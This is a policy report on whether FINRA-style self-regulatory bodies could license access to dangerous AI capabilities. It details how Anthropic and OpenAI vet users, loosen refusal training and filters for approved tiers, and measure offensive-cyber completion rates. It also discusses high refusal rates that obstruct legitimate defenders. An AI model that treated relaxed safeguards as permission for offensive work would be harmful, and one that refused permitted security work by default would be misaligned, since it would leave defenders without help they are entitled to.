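# Supervised self-regulatory organizations as licensing bodies for access to dangerous AI capabilities

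## What is a supervised self-regulatory organization?

A supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private, industry-funded body that writes and enforces binding rules for its industry, while a public agency reviews its rules and decisions. Such bodies have helped regulate American stock markets since 1934. Congress has since used the model for futures trading, power grid reliability and horse racing, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). In 2026 Google, the head of its AI laboratory and the US Treasury Secretary all took up the idea for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Their plans mostly concern which models those companies may release. Whether such a body could also decide who may use a dangerous AI capability is a separate question.

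An independent security tester, whom clients pay to break into their systems before a criminal does, might want an AI model that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI released such a model in November 2026 and said it had helped produce working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. The same model would also help an extortionist, and OpenAI released it only to selected, vetted customers.

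At present the companies decide who gets access. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), individuals can apply only for the lowest of three tiers, which covers defensive work such as analysing malware or confirming that a reported flaw is real. Penetration testing (authorized break-ins) and exploit development require a higher tier open only to organizations, so the tester cannot get that access as an individual, however skilled she is. If Anthropic rejects her application for the lowest tier, she may reapply after seven days. OpenAI also accepts individual applications for its Daybreak Blue tier, and weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

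Restricting a model too much or too little can do harm. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders have met high refusal rates as developers try to avoid arming attackers. Should the company that built the model decide who gets access, or should a government agency or something in between?

A tester, or applicant, is a person or organization that asks for access to a restricted capability. Vetting means checking an applicant's identity, purpose, competence and safeguards before and after access begins. Access licensing means deciding which people or organizations may use the capability.

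### The parts of an SRO

In the early twentieth century, "self-regulation" came to mean control from within a business, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. A modern SRO only partly fits that meaning, because it operates under a statute and a public agency.

A firm must join the SRO to do business in the industry, so it cannot escape a rule by resigning. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) rests much of his case on compulsory membership. He argues that a developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its model later and loses customers, so every developer has a reason to cut corners unless its rivals must follow the same rule. Compulsory membership also makes expulsion a severe penalty. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out in August 2026 that for most brokerage firms,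 expulsion from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO of the US brokerage industry, may amount to exclusion from the securities business.

The industry funds the body, usually through fees, so it does not depend on yearly appropriations from Congress. Thomas first proposed charging fees to AI developers. Three months later he preferred a levy on the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could use its contribution as leverage.

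The rules bind members with the force of law, and the SRO enforces them itself. It inspects members, investigates complaints, and can fine, suspend or expel members. *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2025) distinguishes the 48 national securities exchanges, which make and enforce rules, from a handful of "specialized" SROs that also adjudicate disputes. A body that licensed AI users would have to belong to the specialized group, because each refusal is a ruling on one person's case and some refused applicants will contest it.

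The last part is the supervisor, the public agency that oversees the SRO. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the power grid. Thomas lists a supervisor's main jobs. It approves the SRO's rules or sends them back, approves its budget, hears appeals, and can examine and punish the SRO itself. A member who loses a case can appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court.

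Government control over SROs has varied considerably. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door" and hoped never to use it. But in 1975, after self-regulation had left gaps, Congress made more of the exchanges' rules and disciplinary actions subject to federal approval or review and gave the SEC more power to change those rules. The Cato Institute calls this shift the federalization of self-regulation.

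### From voluntary codes to state licences

*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article from George Washington University, maps private governance from voluntary codes and standards bodies up to organizations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions. With the state's own forms added, the scale looks like this:

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary code | The companies, alone or through a trade body | The companies, any of which may leave |
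| Enforced self-regulation | Each company for itself, with a public agency's approval | The agency, which can punish a company for breaking its own rules |
| Supervised SRO | A private industry body, with the supervisor's approval | The industry body, with appeal to the supervisor and then the courts |
| Direct state licensing | A public agency | The agency, with appeal to the courts |

The Frontier Model Forum, through which most of the large AI developers coordinate on risk, sits in the top row. Thomas describes it as lacking statutory authority, mandatory membership and government oversight, the features that would make it an SRO. The access programmes that the tester faces are also in the top row. Anthropic chose to replace a single level of access with three tiers in October 2026, and it could replace them again. The one partial exception is its highest tier, meant for teams that test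 systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for which Anthropic reviews every organization in collaboration with the US government. The government therefore already takes part in some individual decisions, but no statute sets out how it should do so.

### Models, companies and users

People who call for "a FINRA for AI" often have different decisions in mind for it to make, and a body suited to one decision may be poorly suited to another.

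One decision is whether a model may be released. Under Google's plan, described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to thirty days before launch so that testers could look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. The US government made a cruder release decision in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the restriction, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Their objection illustrates the limit of a decision about a model, which applies to all users at once, defenders and attackers alike.

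Certifying a company is different because the evidence is the developer's own conduct in testing, security and incident handling. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that a law passed in Illinois will require frontier developers to bring in outside auditors, and that California is about to start choosing and supervising independent bodies that check for AI risks. The one personal licence in Thomas's design is also part of certifying companies. He suggests that the SRO could license "safety officers", but these are developers' employees who sign off on safety evaluations, not testers.

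Licensing a user depends on who she is, who her clients are, whether they authorized the tests, and how well she protects her account. A developer could pass every audit and still let in an impostor. The workload also differs. Thomas expects an AI SRO to have perhaps a dozen members, whereas applicants for access are already numerous enough to strain the companies. In early December 2026, Anthropic warned that high demand was making reviews for its middle tier take longer than the two-week target.

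Licensing users also requires someone to control access to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot limit use to licensed users. For such models, Thomas instead proposes approving the models themselves through a public registry of those that have passed tests and that businesses may deploy.

These differences affect whether the SRO form fits. It is usually justified on the grounds that the regulated firms are also members, who elect part of the board, help draft the rules, and accept discipline from a body in which they have a voice. If frontier developers are the members of an AI SRO, it would govern the tester without giving her a vote. Users could instead be required to register with the body, as individual brokers do with FINRA, but registration alone would give them duties and no influence.

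### The case for the hybrid, and the case against

Supporters of an AI SRO argue first that it would have expertise the government lacks. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Much of the relevant knowledge is proprietary or held by people who work at the laboratories. An SRO can borrow those people and hire its own experts. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which industry fees could cover but Congress will not let the government pay a civil servant.

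A supervised self-regulatory organization can also change its rules quickly. In securities regulation, a minor rule change can take effect on the day of publication, with 60 days for the public to comment and for the SEC to reverse it, and a full rewrite often takes a few months. Thomas adds a newer political argument, that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will but cannot remove the board of a private nonprofit. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages, but says it never has.

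He makes these arguments about testing models, and they apply only partly to vetting a tester who applies for access. Developers know best what a model can do, and they hold the usage records that might expose an abuser. But checking whether an applicant is who she claims to be, and whether a bank really hired her, doesn't require an engineer paid a million dollars. A professional register or a background check can settle much of that, and a public agency could run either. The argument about speed applies better. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier in two days, and defenders would notice the delay if a licensing office took months.

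Critics doubt that such bodies enforce their rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, found "little evidence" that FINRA adequately polices brokers, even with SEC oversight. They add that FINRA enforces federal securities laws built up over nearly a century, along with its own standards. An AI organization would have no comparable laws to enforce. This lack matters more for users than for models, because a licence achieves little unless misusing it or going without one has legal consequences.

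The other complaint is about FINRA's power. Burton's *Reforming FINRA* (2017), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, described FINRA as largely unaccountable to the industry or the public, and as lacking the due process that people normally expect of a regulator. In 2023 the chair of a House subcommittee faulted it for being both too powerful and too timid, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023). Both charges can be true, since a regulator may treat people who cannot fight back more harshly than those who can, but they call for opposite remedies. The Cato Institute argues on constitutional grounds that a private body that coerces people needs close public supervision, which brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that the private body was meant to avoid.

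Some worry that established firms will write rules to keep others out. Thomas argues that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so the cost of compliance adds little to the barrier. This is reasonable for rival developers, but it doesn't apply to a tester working alone, for whom the licence is the only barrier.

### Regulatory capture and its signs

Most of these objections concern regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense. A captured regulator's errors tend to favor the industry. Industry influence alone is not capture, or every SRO would be captured by definition. A bad decision isn't necessarily capture either, since it may come from haste or ignorance. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, treats capture as the central problem for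 AI policy, which he thinks could lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors.

Capture has to be inferred from signs, and the easiest to check is the make-up of the board. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry governors, yet the Council on Foreign Relations reports continuing concern about "composition drift", in which the public members' shifting conflicts of interest move the board away from public priorities. Detecting this drift requires checking where the independent members worked before and what they own, not just counting seats.

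Another sign is a membership boundary that favours existing members. Thomas, who supports the model, admits that incumbents would want to set this boundary to their own advantage, so he has the supervisor set it. The third is lopsided enforcement, where small firms and outsiders bear the heavy penalties while large members settle quietly, or a body that writes only the minimum rules its statute requires.

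If developers captured the licensing body, independent testers could find it either easier or harder to get access. Developers have a reason to want lax vetting because each approved user is a paying customer, but a developer that sells its own security tools would have a reason to want independent testers kept out. A useful comparison would be how often the body refuses lone applicants and large customers who present the same evidence, and how often each group misuses the access it gets.

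## How do AI companies vet users of dangerous capabilities today?

An AI developer can block dangerous requests by training the model to refuse them or by running separate software that reads the exchange and cuts it off. OpenAI uses both, and relaxes one or both on the accounts of vetted users. In August 2026, its lower tier for security professionals switched off the screening software, and its higher tier offered a model trained to refuse less, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). An outside licensing body could decide who qualifies for this access, but the developer would still have to change the account's settings.

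### Anthropic: from an invitation list to three tiers

Anthropic began by choosing the users itself. In April 2026 it withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, through Project Glasswing. It later invited about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries, which had to meet its security requirements before getting access, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic picked partners by how much damage an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion favors the defenders with the most to lose, but it excludes anyone whose own systems are small, including testers who protect other people's systems.

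The list was short because Anthropic did not think its safeguards were strong and precise enough for a wider release. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*, no other developer had yet built such safeguards either, to Anthropic's knowledge.

Also in April, Anthropic offered a form, *Cyber Use Case*, to ordinary customers whose legitimate security work its software had blocked. This was the first version of the Cyber Verification Program. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) reported being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes into the current three tiers. Glasswing members moved into the top tier, Specialized Access, without needing new approval for the models they already used, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026).

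To get Defense Access, Anthropic's lowest tier, an individual must show a government photo ID, describe their security work and accept the terms, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organization must give its legal name, address and registration number. It must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the credentials that let software call the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic does not ask for a certificate of skill at this tier.

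Approval covers only the user's own work. An independent tester may use the model to look for bugs on her own behalf, but she needs a second approval to use it for clients. The second approval is the more important one for testers who earn their living from clients, but Anthropic currently grants it mostly for managed services, in which the customer receives finished reports and never sees the model's raw output.

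The middle tier, Red Team Access, permits authorized break-ins, and here Anthropic asks for real evidence of competence:

| Applicant | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|
| A company's in-house team | Proof of a security programme, such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty at least a year old; the team's lead and size; confirmation that someone with authority approves each test in advance; certificates, published work or a redacted test report |
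| A government team | The same, without the proof of a security programme |
| An established testing firm | One outside credential, such as accreditation from CREST, a certification body for testers, or recent credit for finding a catalogued flaw |
| A smaller testing firm | A business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference |

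Certification bodies, auditors and company registries issue most of these documents, so part of the checking has already been done. Anthropic prefers links to public registries over LinkedIn profiles or screenshots. A licensing body could check the same certificates. Under the last row, a tester could not get around the ban on individuals just by setting up a one-person company. She would still be one certified tester short, unless she already had a credential such as credit for finding a recent flaw.

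Anthropic also asks Red Team applicants to attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Attestation is weaker than inspection, but Anthropic's software enforces a few of the rules automatically. A workspace stays inactive until its settings comply, and an organization that exceeds its limit of 75 approved users loses all access until it is back within the limit. Specialized Access allows 25 users, and applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems and must name the work that the middle tier blocks.

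After approving a customer, Anthropic keeps the customer's data to look for misuse, and by default people review whatever its automated monitors flag. Organizations already exempt from data retention may keep that exemption within the programme. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

Anthropic tested the effect of its access tiers on Claude Opus 5.5 using CyScenarioBench, a set of ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. Without approval, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68 per cent. That is almost the same as the 67.6 per cent it completed with no safeguards, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders*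 (2026) reported. In this test, Red Team Access removed the technical barrier to cyber operations, leaving only vetting, monitoring and the contract as protection. The test provides little evidence of how often the safeguards obstruct defenders, because all ten tasks were attacks.

### OpenAI: Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started with a programme that individuals could join, Trusted Access for Cyber. It launched the programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and added further tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it reorganized the programme into two tiers under its Daybreak brand, Blue for most defenders and Red for authorized attack work.

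An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, hold a paid plan and pass an identity check. They must also protect their account with a physical security key, a small device that they plug in to sign in. OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October to comply, and it withdraws approval from anyone who no longer has a qualifying key. The key requirement guards against a criminal taking over an honest tester's account, a risk that background checks don't address.

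Only businesses can apply for Red. OpenAI says that some individuals have it as an exception but that nobody can apply for an exception. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most capable hacking model, requires a further approval. An organization applies by describing its security capabilities, its planned work and the account it will use. After approval, its administrators choose which employees get access, and the relaxed setting stays off until someone switches it on.

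The organization also signs a contract with OpenAI. A false statement on the application is a material breach. The customer must report suspected misuse immediately and cover whatever OpenAI has to pay third parties because of a violation, without the usual cap on liability. OpenAI may suspend or end access without a refund, in its "sole discretion". Such contracts give a private licence some legal force even where no statute does. But the customer owes these duties to OpenAI, so a hospital attacked by an approved user would gain no rights from them.

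Governments apply through a separate route, which covers only defensive work on government systems or government-validated infrastructure. OpenAI says that several public bodies have access to its cyber models, including the EU's cyber agency ENISA, the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and a NATO agency. When a company decides which public authorities may have a capability, it is making something close to a foreign-policy decision.

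OpenAI also measured how often its models complied with requests for advanced work, such as building chains of exploits, at each access tier. Its general model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, complied with 1.5 per cent of requests with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. The specialized model in the Red tier complied with 95.0 per cent. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, complied with 57.3 per cent, and security researchers had complained about its persistent refusals.

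These figures and Anthropic's come from different kinds of tests, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but both show that the tier open to individuals barely helps with offensive work, while the tier for organizations opens nearly all of it. The gap at OpenAI has grown since August. By late November 2026, Blue approval alone reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models but not on the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. A lone tester is limited mainly because she is not an organization, which has little to do with her skill or honesty.

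### Refusals, reasons and second chances

Anthropic lets unsuccessful applicants keep any tier they were granted, and advises them to reapply if they can offer stronger evidence. On its help page, it promises to email a decision but not to give reasons, and it offers no appeal to a different reviewer. In October 2026 Anthropic listed general grounds for its decisions: the nature of the applicant's work, whether Anthropic could confirm the applicant's identity, the risk that a government might compel access, and whether the applicant mainly served military, intelligence or police customers. By early December the list was gone from the page. An applicant who does defensive work for an army might therefore never learn that she was rejected because of her customers.

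OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed verification or describe the checks behind it, and its customer forum contains several complaints about this. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher at a very large company wrote that he had passed the ID check, but OpenAI still told him it could not verify him or that his account was ineligible. A colleague on his team was verified after trying several devices. The researcher said Anthropic had approved him at once. The reply, signed "Smith", said the programme "does not support retries or appeals".

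Another user lost access in July because his paid plan had lapsed, and he could not regain it after buying a new plan, according to his post *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*. *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* is a first-hand account from a user who had held access since April, but whose work email did not support the new security settings. He opened a personal account, as support had suggested, but the system denied that account access.

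A few forum posts can't show how common such refusals are, since people who pass verification rarely write about it. Nobody has independently confirmed these stories either, but OpenAI's help pages confirm the policy that the writers complained about. OpenAI has also admitted that a technical fault in its verification process affected some individual Blue accounts. It removed access from those accounts, apologized, and told the users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee that they would get their access back.

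Nobody seems to have judged the applicants in these cases dangerous. The problems were with identity checks, account types and lapsed plans. A human reviewer with the power to correct records could have settled most of the cases quickly, and a shared licensing office might do this work better than a software company's support desk.

### Biology

OpenAI has three routes for biologists. The first gives vetted organizations use of its general models for legitimate life-sciences work after they supply details about themselves and their plans, as OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes. The second gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model OpenAI built for biological research. At launch, OpenAI offered it only to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*.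 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* named Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the customers the company was working with. OpenAI has since added the third route, a plan for laboratories at US universities, with separate verification. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* states that a subscription alone doesn't give access.

The third route works more like a grant competition. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers free use of the model for disease surveillance, epidemic modelling and the development of medical countermeasures, and asks applicants how their project would make society more resilient. OpenAI weighs the public value of the research as well as the trustworthiness of the researcher. An ID check can't establish public value, and reasonable experts may disagree about it.

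Anthropic controls access to biology capabilities through a second version of the same model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is available only through trusted access. *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, by the blogger George Liu, lists a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside the cyber program. Approval for cyber work does not extend to biology, and Anthropic's biology safeguards remain in every cyber tier, so a company that did both kinds of work would have to pass two reviews by the same developer.

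Less is public about how either company monitors approved biologists or responds to laboratories it turns down. The forum complaints all come from security researchers. Biologists may have fewer complaints, or fewer of them may apply, since most of these routes are for organizations.

### What works, and what the companies have not disclosed

The cyber programmes do several things that a public licensing office would struggle to do. They fit the level of access to the user's work, and Anthropic lets applicants for a higher tier use a lower one while they wait. The programmes have also tightened their rules within months, for instance by requiring physical security keys.

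Vetted users have also found many software flaws. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. That total comes from 33 reports by only some of the partners, who sorted their findings in different ways, and Anthropic believes the true number is at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Poland's national cyber team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in one maker's router software, which the maker has fixed. These results are good evidence that capable defenders benefit from access, but much weaker evidence that the vetting is sound, because users would also find flaws under a programme that let in too many people.

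Neither company appears to have published how many people or organizations have applied for access, or how many it has approved or refused. The closest figure for Glasswing is the roughly 200 organizations invited to it. For OpenAI, TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reports that the company planned in April to expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

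Both companies admit that their safeguards sometimes block legitimate work, and Anthropic warns that this will still happen to approved users. Neither says how often it happens in real use. They also do not appear to have published how many approved users they have caught misusing the models, or how many accounts OpenAI's verification fault affected. Nor do they appear to have explained what the US government does when it reviews a Specialized Access application, or whether it can veto one. Without refusal and misuse figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the ban on individuals keeps out many criminals or mainly honest people who work alone.

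The two companies also vet separately. The researcher on OpenAI's forum had Anthropic's approval, but it didn't help him at OpenAI. More worryingly, a person who lost access at Anthropic for abusing it could apply to OpenAI without OpenAI knowing about the abuse. Nothing in the two companies' help pages or in OpenAI's contract terms provides for one to tell the other when it expels a user.

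## Who has proposed an industry body for AI, and would it license users?

Several people and companies proposed industry bodies for AI in 2026, but none appears to have suggested that the body vet users. Their plans mainly cover testing models and checking companies and auditors, so developers would still decide who gets access to dangerous capabilities. A body that served every developer could prevent a user expelled by one company from starting again at another.

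### From Thomas's article to the Treasury's plan

Thomas published his first article in April, while he was a law student at Harvard. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for its new releases, explaining that unilateral promises made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead". To Thomas, this showed that competition would keep any developer from being careful alone. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency, which would recognize the Frontier Model Forum as the industry's SRO. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

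In his example, a developer builds a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were poor, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company, and the agency could sue if the SRO did nothing. In extreme cases, the SRO could bar a developer from operating.

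In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal AI policy. Only Google adopted the FINRA structure, calling its version a "FARO". Google wanted the body's rules to cover foreign models too. It hoped that each country would eventually test its own companies' models and recognize other countries' approvals.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, followed in mid-July with a personal essay asking the United States to set up an organization to test the most powerful systems before their public release. He wrote that funding would "likely mostly come from industry" because the body would need world-class staff and a lot of computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Independent technical experts would sit on the board and review models, and the body would work with government agencies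 and national laboratories on tests for cyber and biological threats. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that it would be voluntary at first.

Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of the story, reports that Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-enabled hacking. AI companies wanted predictable treatment after the government had used export controls against Anthropic and made OpenAI change a model before release. Both industries would help set the standards. President Trump had not yet reviewed the plan, and Bloomberg could not establish which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it or what the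 SEC would do.

Thomas responded at the end of July with a more detailed design. Member companies would now elect the industry's seats, to make it harder for one company to push through a rule that suited only itself. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and a new governor would need majority support from both groups. He doubted that the SEC was the right supervisor because, despite its unmatched experience with SROs, it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances needed to judge whether a model could help make a weapon. He preferred to build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

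Thomas also criticized the other plans for neglecting enforcement. Their proposers broadly agreed that models should meet a standard before release, but did not explain who would check, or what would happen if a developer contested a finding or ignored it. Those questions matter just as much for access licensing, where a person might contest a finding that they can't be trusted.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

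By September the companies were preparing to go ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

The Information, a technology news site, then reported that the three companies planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan (2026) relayed these details in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but had not independently verified them. According to follow-up reports, the body would set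 standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. None of the reports explained how it would enforce its standards.

The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026, although their own deadline had not yet passed. There had also been "no new laws, no real enforcement" from the government since the autumn, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from 2 December.

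The Standards Authority would be less like FINRA than its planners' comparison suggests, because membership would be voluntary and it would have no supervisor. A developer that disliked a ruling could resign. In that respect it would be close to the Frontier Model Forum, with auditor certification added.

### A federal agency, a voluntary accord and California's auditors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for the government itself to decide, through a federal agency similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He wrote that a model that failed to meet high safety standards should have its release "blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted the agency to have this power from its first day, whereas Hassabis wanted to begin with voluntary participation.

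Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with employee-level access. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and wanted the government to be able to halt development of a dangerous model. He wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", even though Anthropic had been helping to plan a self-regulatory body. The two positions are compatible if he sees the Standards Authority as a stopgap, but his remark weakens the case for making it permanent.

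OpenAI's plan would make CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to Institute for Security and Technology (2026) staff. OpenAI also wanted Congress to copy safety laws from California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then stop states from making their own. Sam Altman, its chief executive, has separately favoured an international forum similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body would deal with governments and laboratories rather than decide whether an individual security tester may use a hacking model.

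On 29 September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company could break its promises without breaking the law.

California has focused on regulating those who check AI companies. Under SB 813, as Thomas described the bill in April, a state commission would set standards for private "independent verification organizations" and license them. Those organizations would examine AI companies, and companies that passed could gain some protection from lawsuits. Participation would be voluntary, and AI companies would have no direct role in writing the standards. Thomas thought the lack of a direct role would leave the commission short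 of inside knowledge, although it also makes regulatory capture harder. California has since enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, whose 2025 version required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency that would also collect complaints about them.

The proposers left many of the details open:

| Proposal | Who pays | Who sits on the board | Who supervises | What it approves or licenses | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
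| Thomas (April, revised July) | Developers at first; computing providers in the revised version | Developers and independent governors | A federal agency that draws on CAISI | Models, and developers' safety officers | Fines, suspension of a model, a bar on operating |
| Google's FARO (June) | Industry | Unclear | A federal agency | Models | Unclear |
| Hassabis (July) | Mostly industry | Independent technical experts | The federal government | Models | Unclear |
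| Bessent's plan (July) | Unclear | Unclear | The SEC | Models | Unclear |
| Standards Authority (September) | Presumably its members | Unclear | No public agency | Auditors | Unclear |
| Amodei's agency (June) | Unclear | No industry board | The government runs it | Models | Blocking or reversing a release |
| White House Accord (September) | Presumably each company | No shared board | No agency with legal powers | Nothing | None in law |
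| California's SB 813 (as of April) | Unclear | A state commission | The state | Verification organizations | Presumably loss of the licence |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 version) | Unclear | No industry board | The state | Auditors, through enrolment | Unclear |

### Would any of them vet users?

The table's licensing column has no entry for users. Thomas's proposed public registry of open-weight models comes closest to a rule about them. A business that deployed one of these models would have to attest, under penalty, that it had not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards. This duty concerns the software the business runs, and nobody would check who the business was or what it meant to do with the model.

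A more direct proposal came from outside the debate about industry bodies. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argued in November that a capable enough model changes the threat before anyone uses it to commit an offence. He wanted developers to notify a regulator confidentially, assess the risks and offer different levels of access where a model has serious hacking ability and the danger is foreseeable. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, he presented this as an alternative to licensing. The regulator would know that access levels existed but wouldn't necessarily decide who qualified for them.

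One likely reason the proposals omit user licensing is that the proposers were reacting to fights over releases. The June restriction on Anthropic's newest models targeted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The companies concluded that they needed a more predictable approval process for models. But the episode was also a failure of user vetting, because with reliable identity records Anthropic could have obeyed the directive without locking out Americans. A licensing body could have supplied such records for the security professionals on its register, though not for the general public.

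Another possible reason is that developers want to keep control over who their customers are. Thomas's main argument nevertheless applies to vetting as well as to testing. A developer that checks applicants carefully turns away paying customers, who may go to a less careful rival. Each developer therefore has a reason to relax its checks unless the others are bound by the same rule. There is little evidence so far that developers are competing in this way. OpenAI tightened its account security rules during 2026, and both companies reserved their most dangerous tiers for organizations. But only two companies' programmes are well documented, and they have had less than a year to compete over vetted users.

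A body that approved models could still regulate access indirectly. In Thomas's example, a developer whose model fails a test must add safeguards before release. One safeguard would be to limit the model to vetted users, and the SRO would then have to judge whether the vetting was good enough. It could set a minimum standard, such as an identity check and a physical security key, and inspect the developer's records after release. Certified auditors could do the same under the Standards Authority.

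Setting common rules for developers would be a smaller change than licensing users, because each developer would keep making its own decisions. It might raise standards at the most careless company. However, an applicant would still have to apply separately to each developer, and a refused applicant would have nobody new to appeal to. Companies also wouldn't learn that another had expelled a user unless the rules required them to share that information.

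### The objections and the replies

Most critics of an industry body expect the largest companies to control it. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, fears this kind of capture, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes a version of it as "composition drift."

Thomas replies that every form of regulation risks capture, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby in private. An SRO would at least make them argue in public, through formal comments on draft rules. He also thinks a dozen members would be easier to watch than FINRA's 3,000 or more, among whom a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide. But he concedes that a small membership concentrates power, and he relies on independent governors, whistleblower protections and an active supervisor to offset this. The Standards Authority, as reported, would have no supervisor. Anyone who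 accepts Thomas's reply to Steele therefore has a reason to oppose the Standards Authority, the only industry body that companies were preparing to launch.

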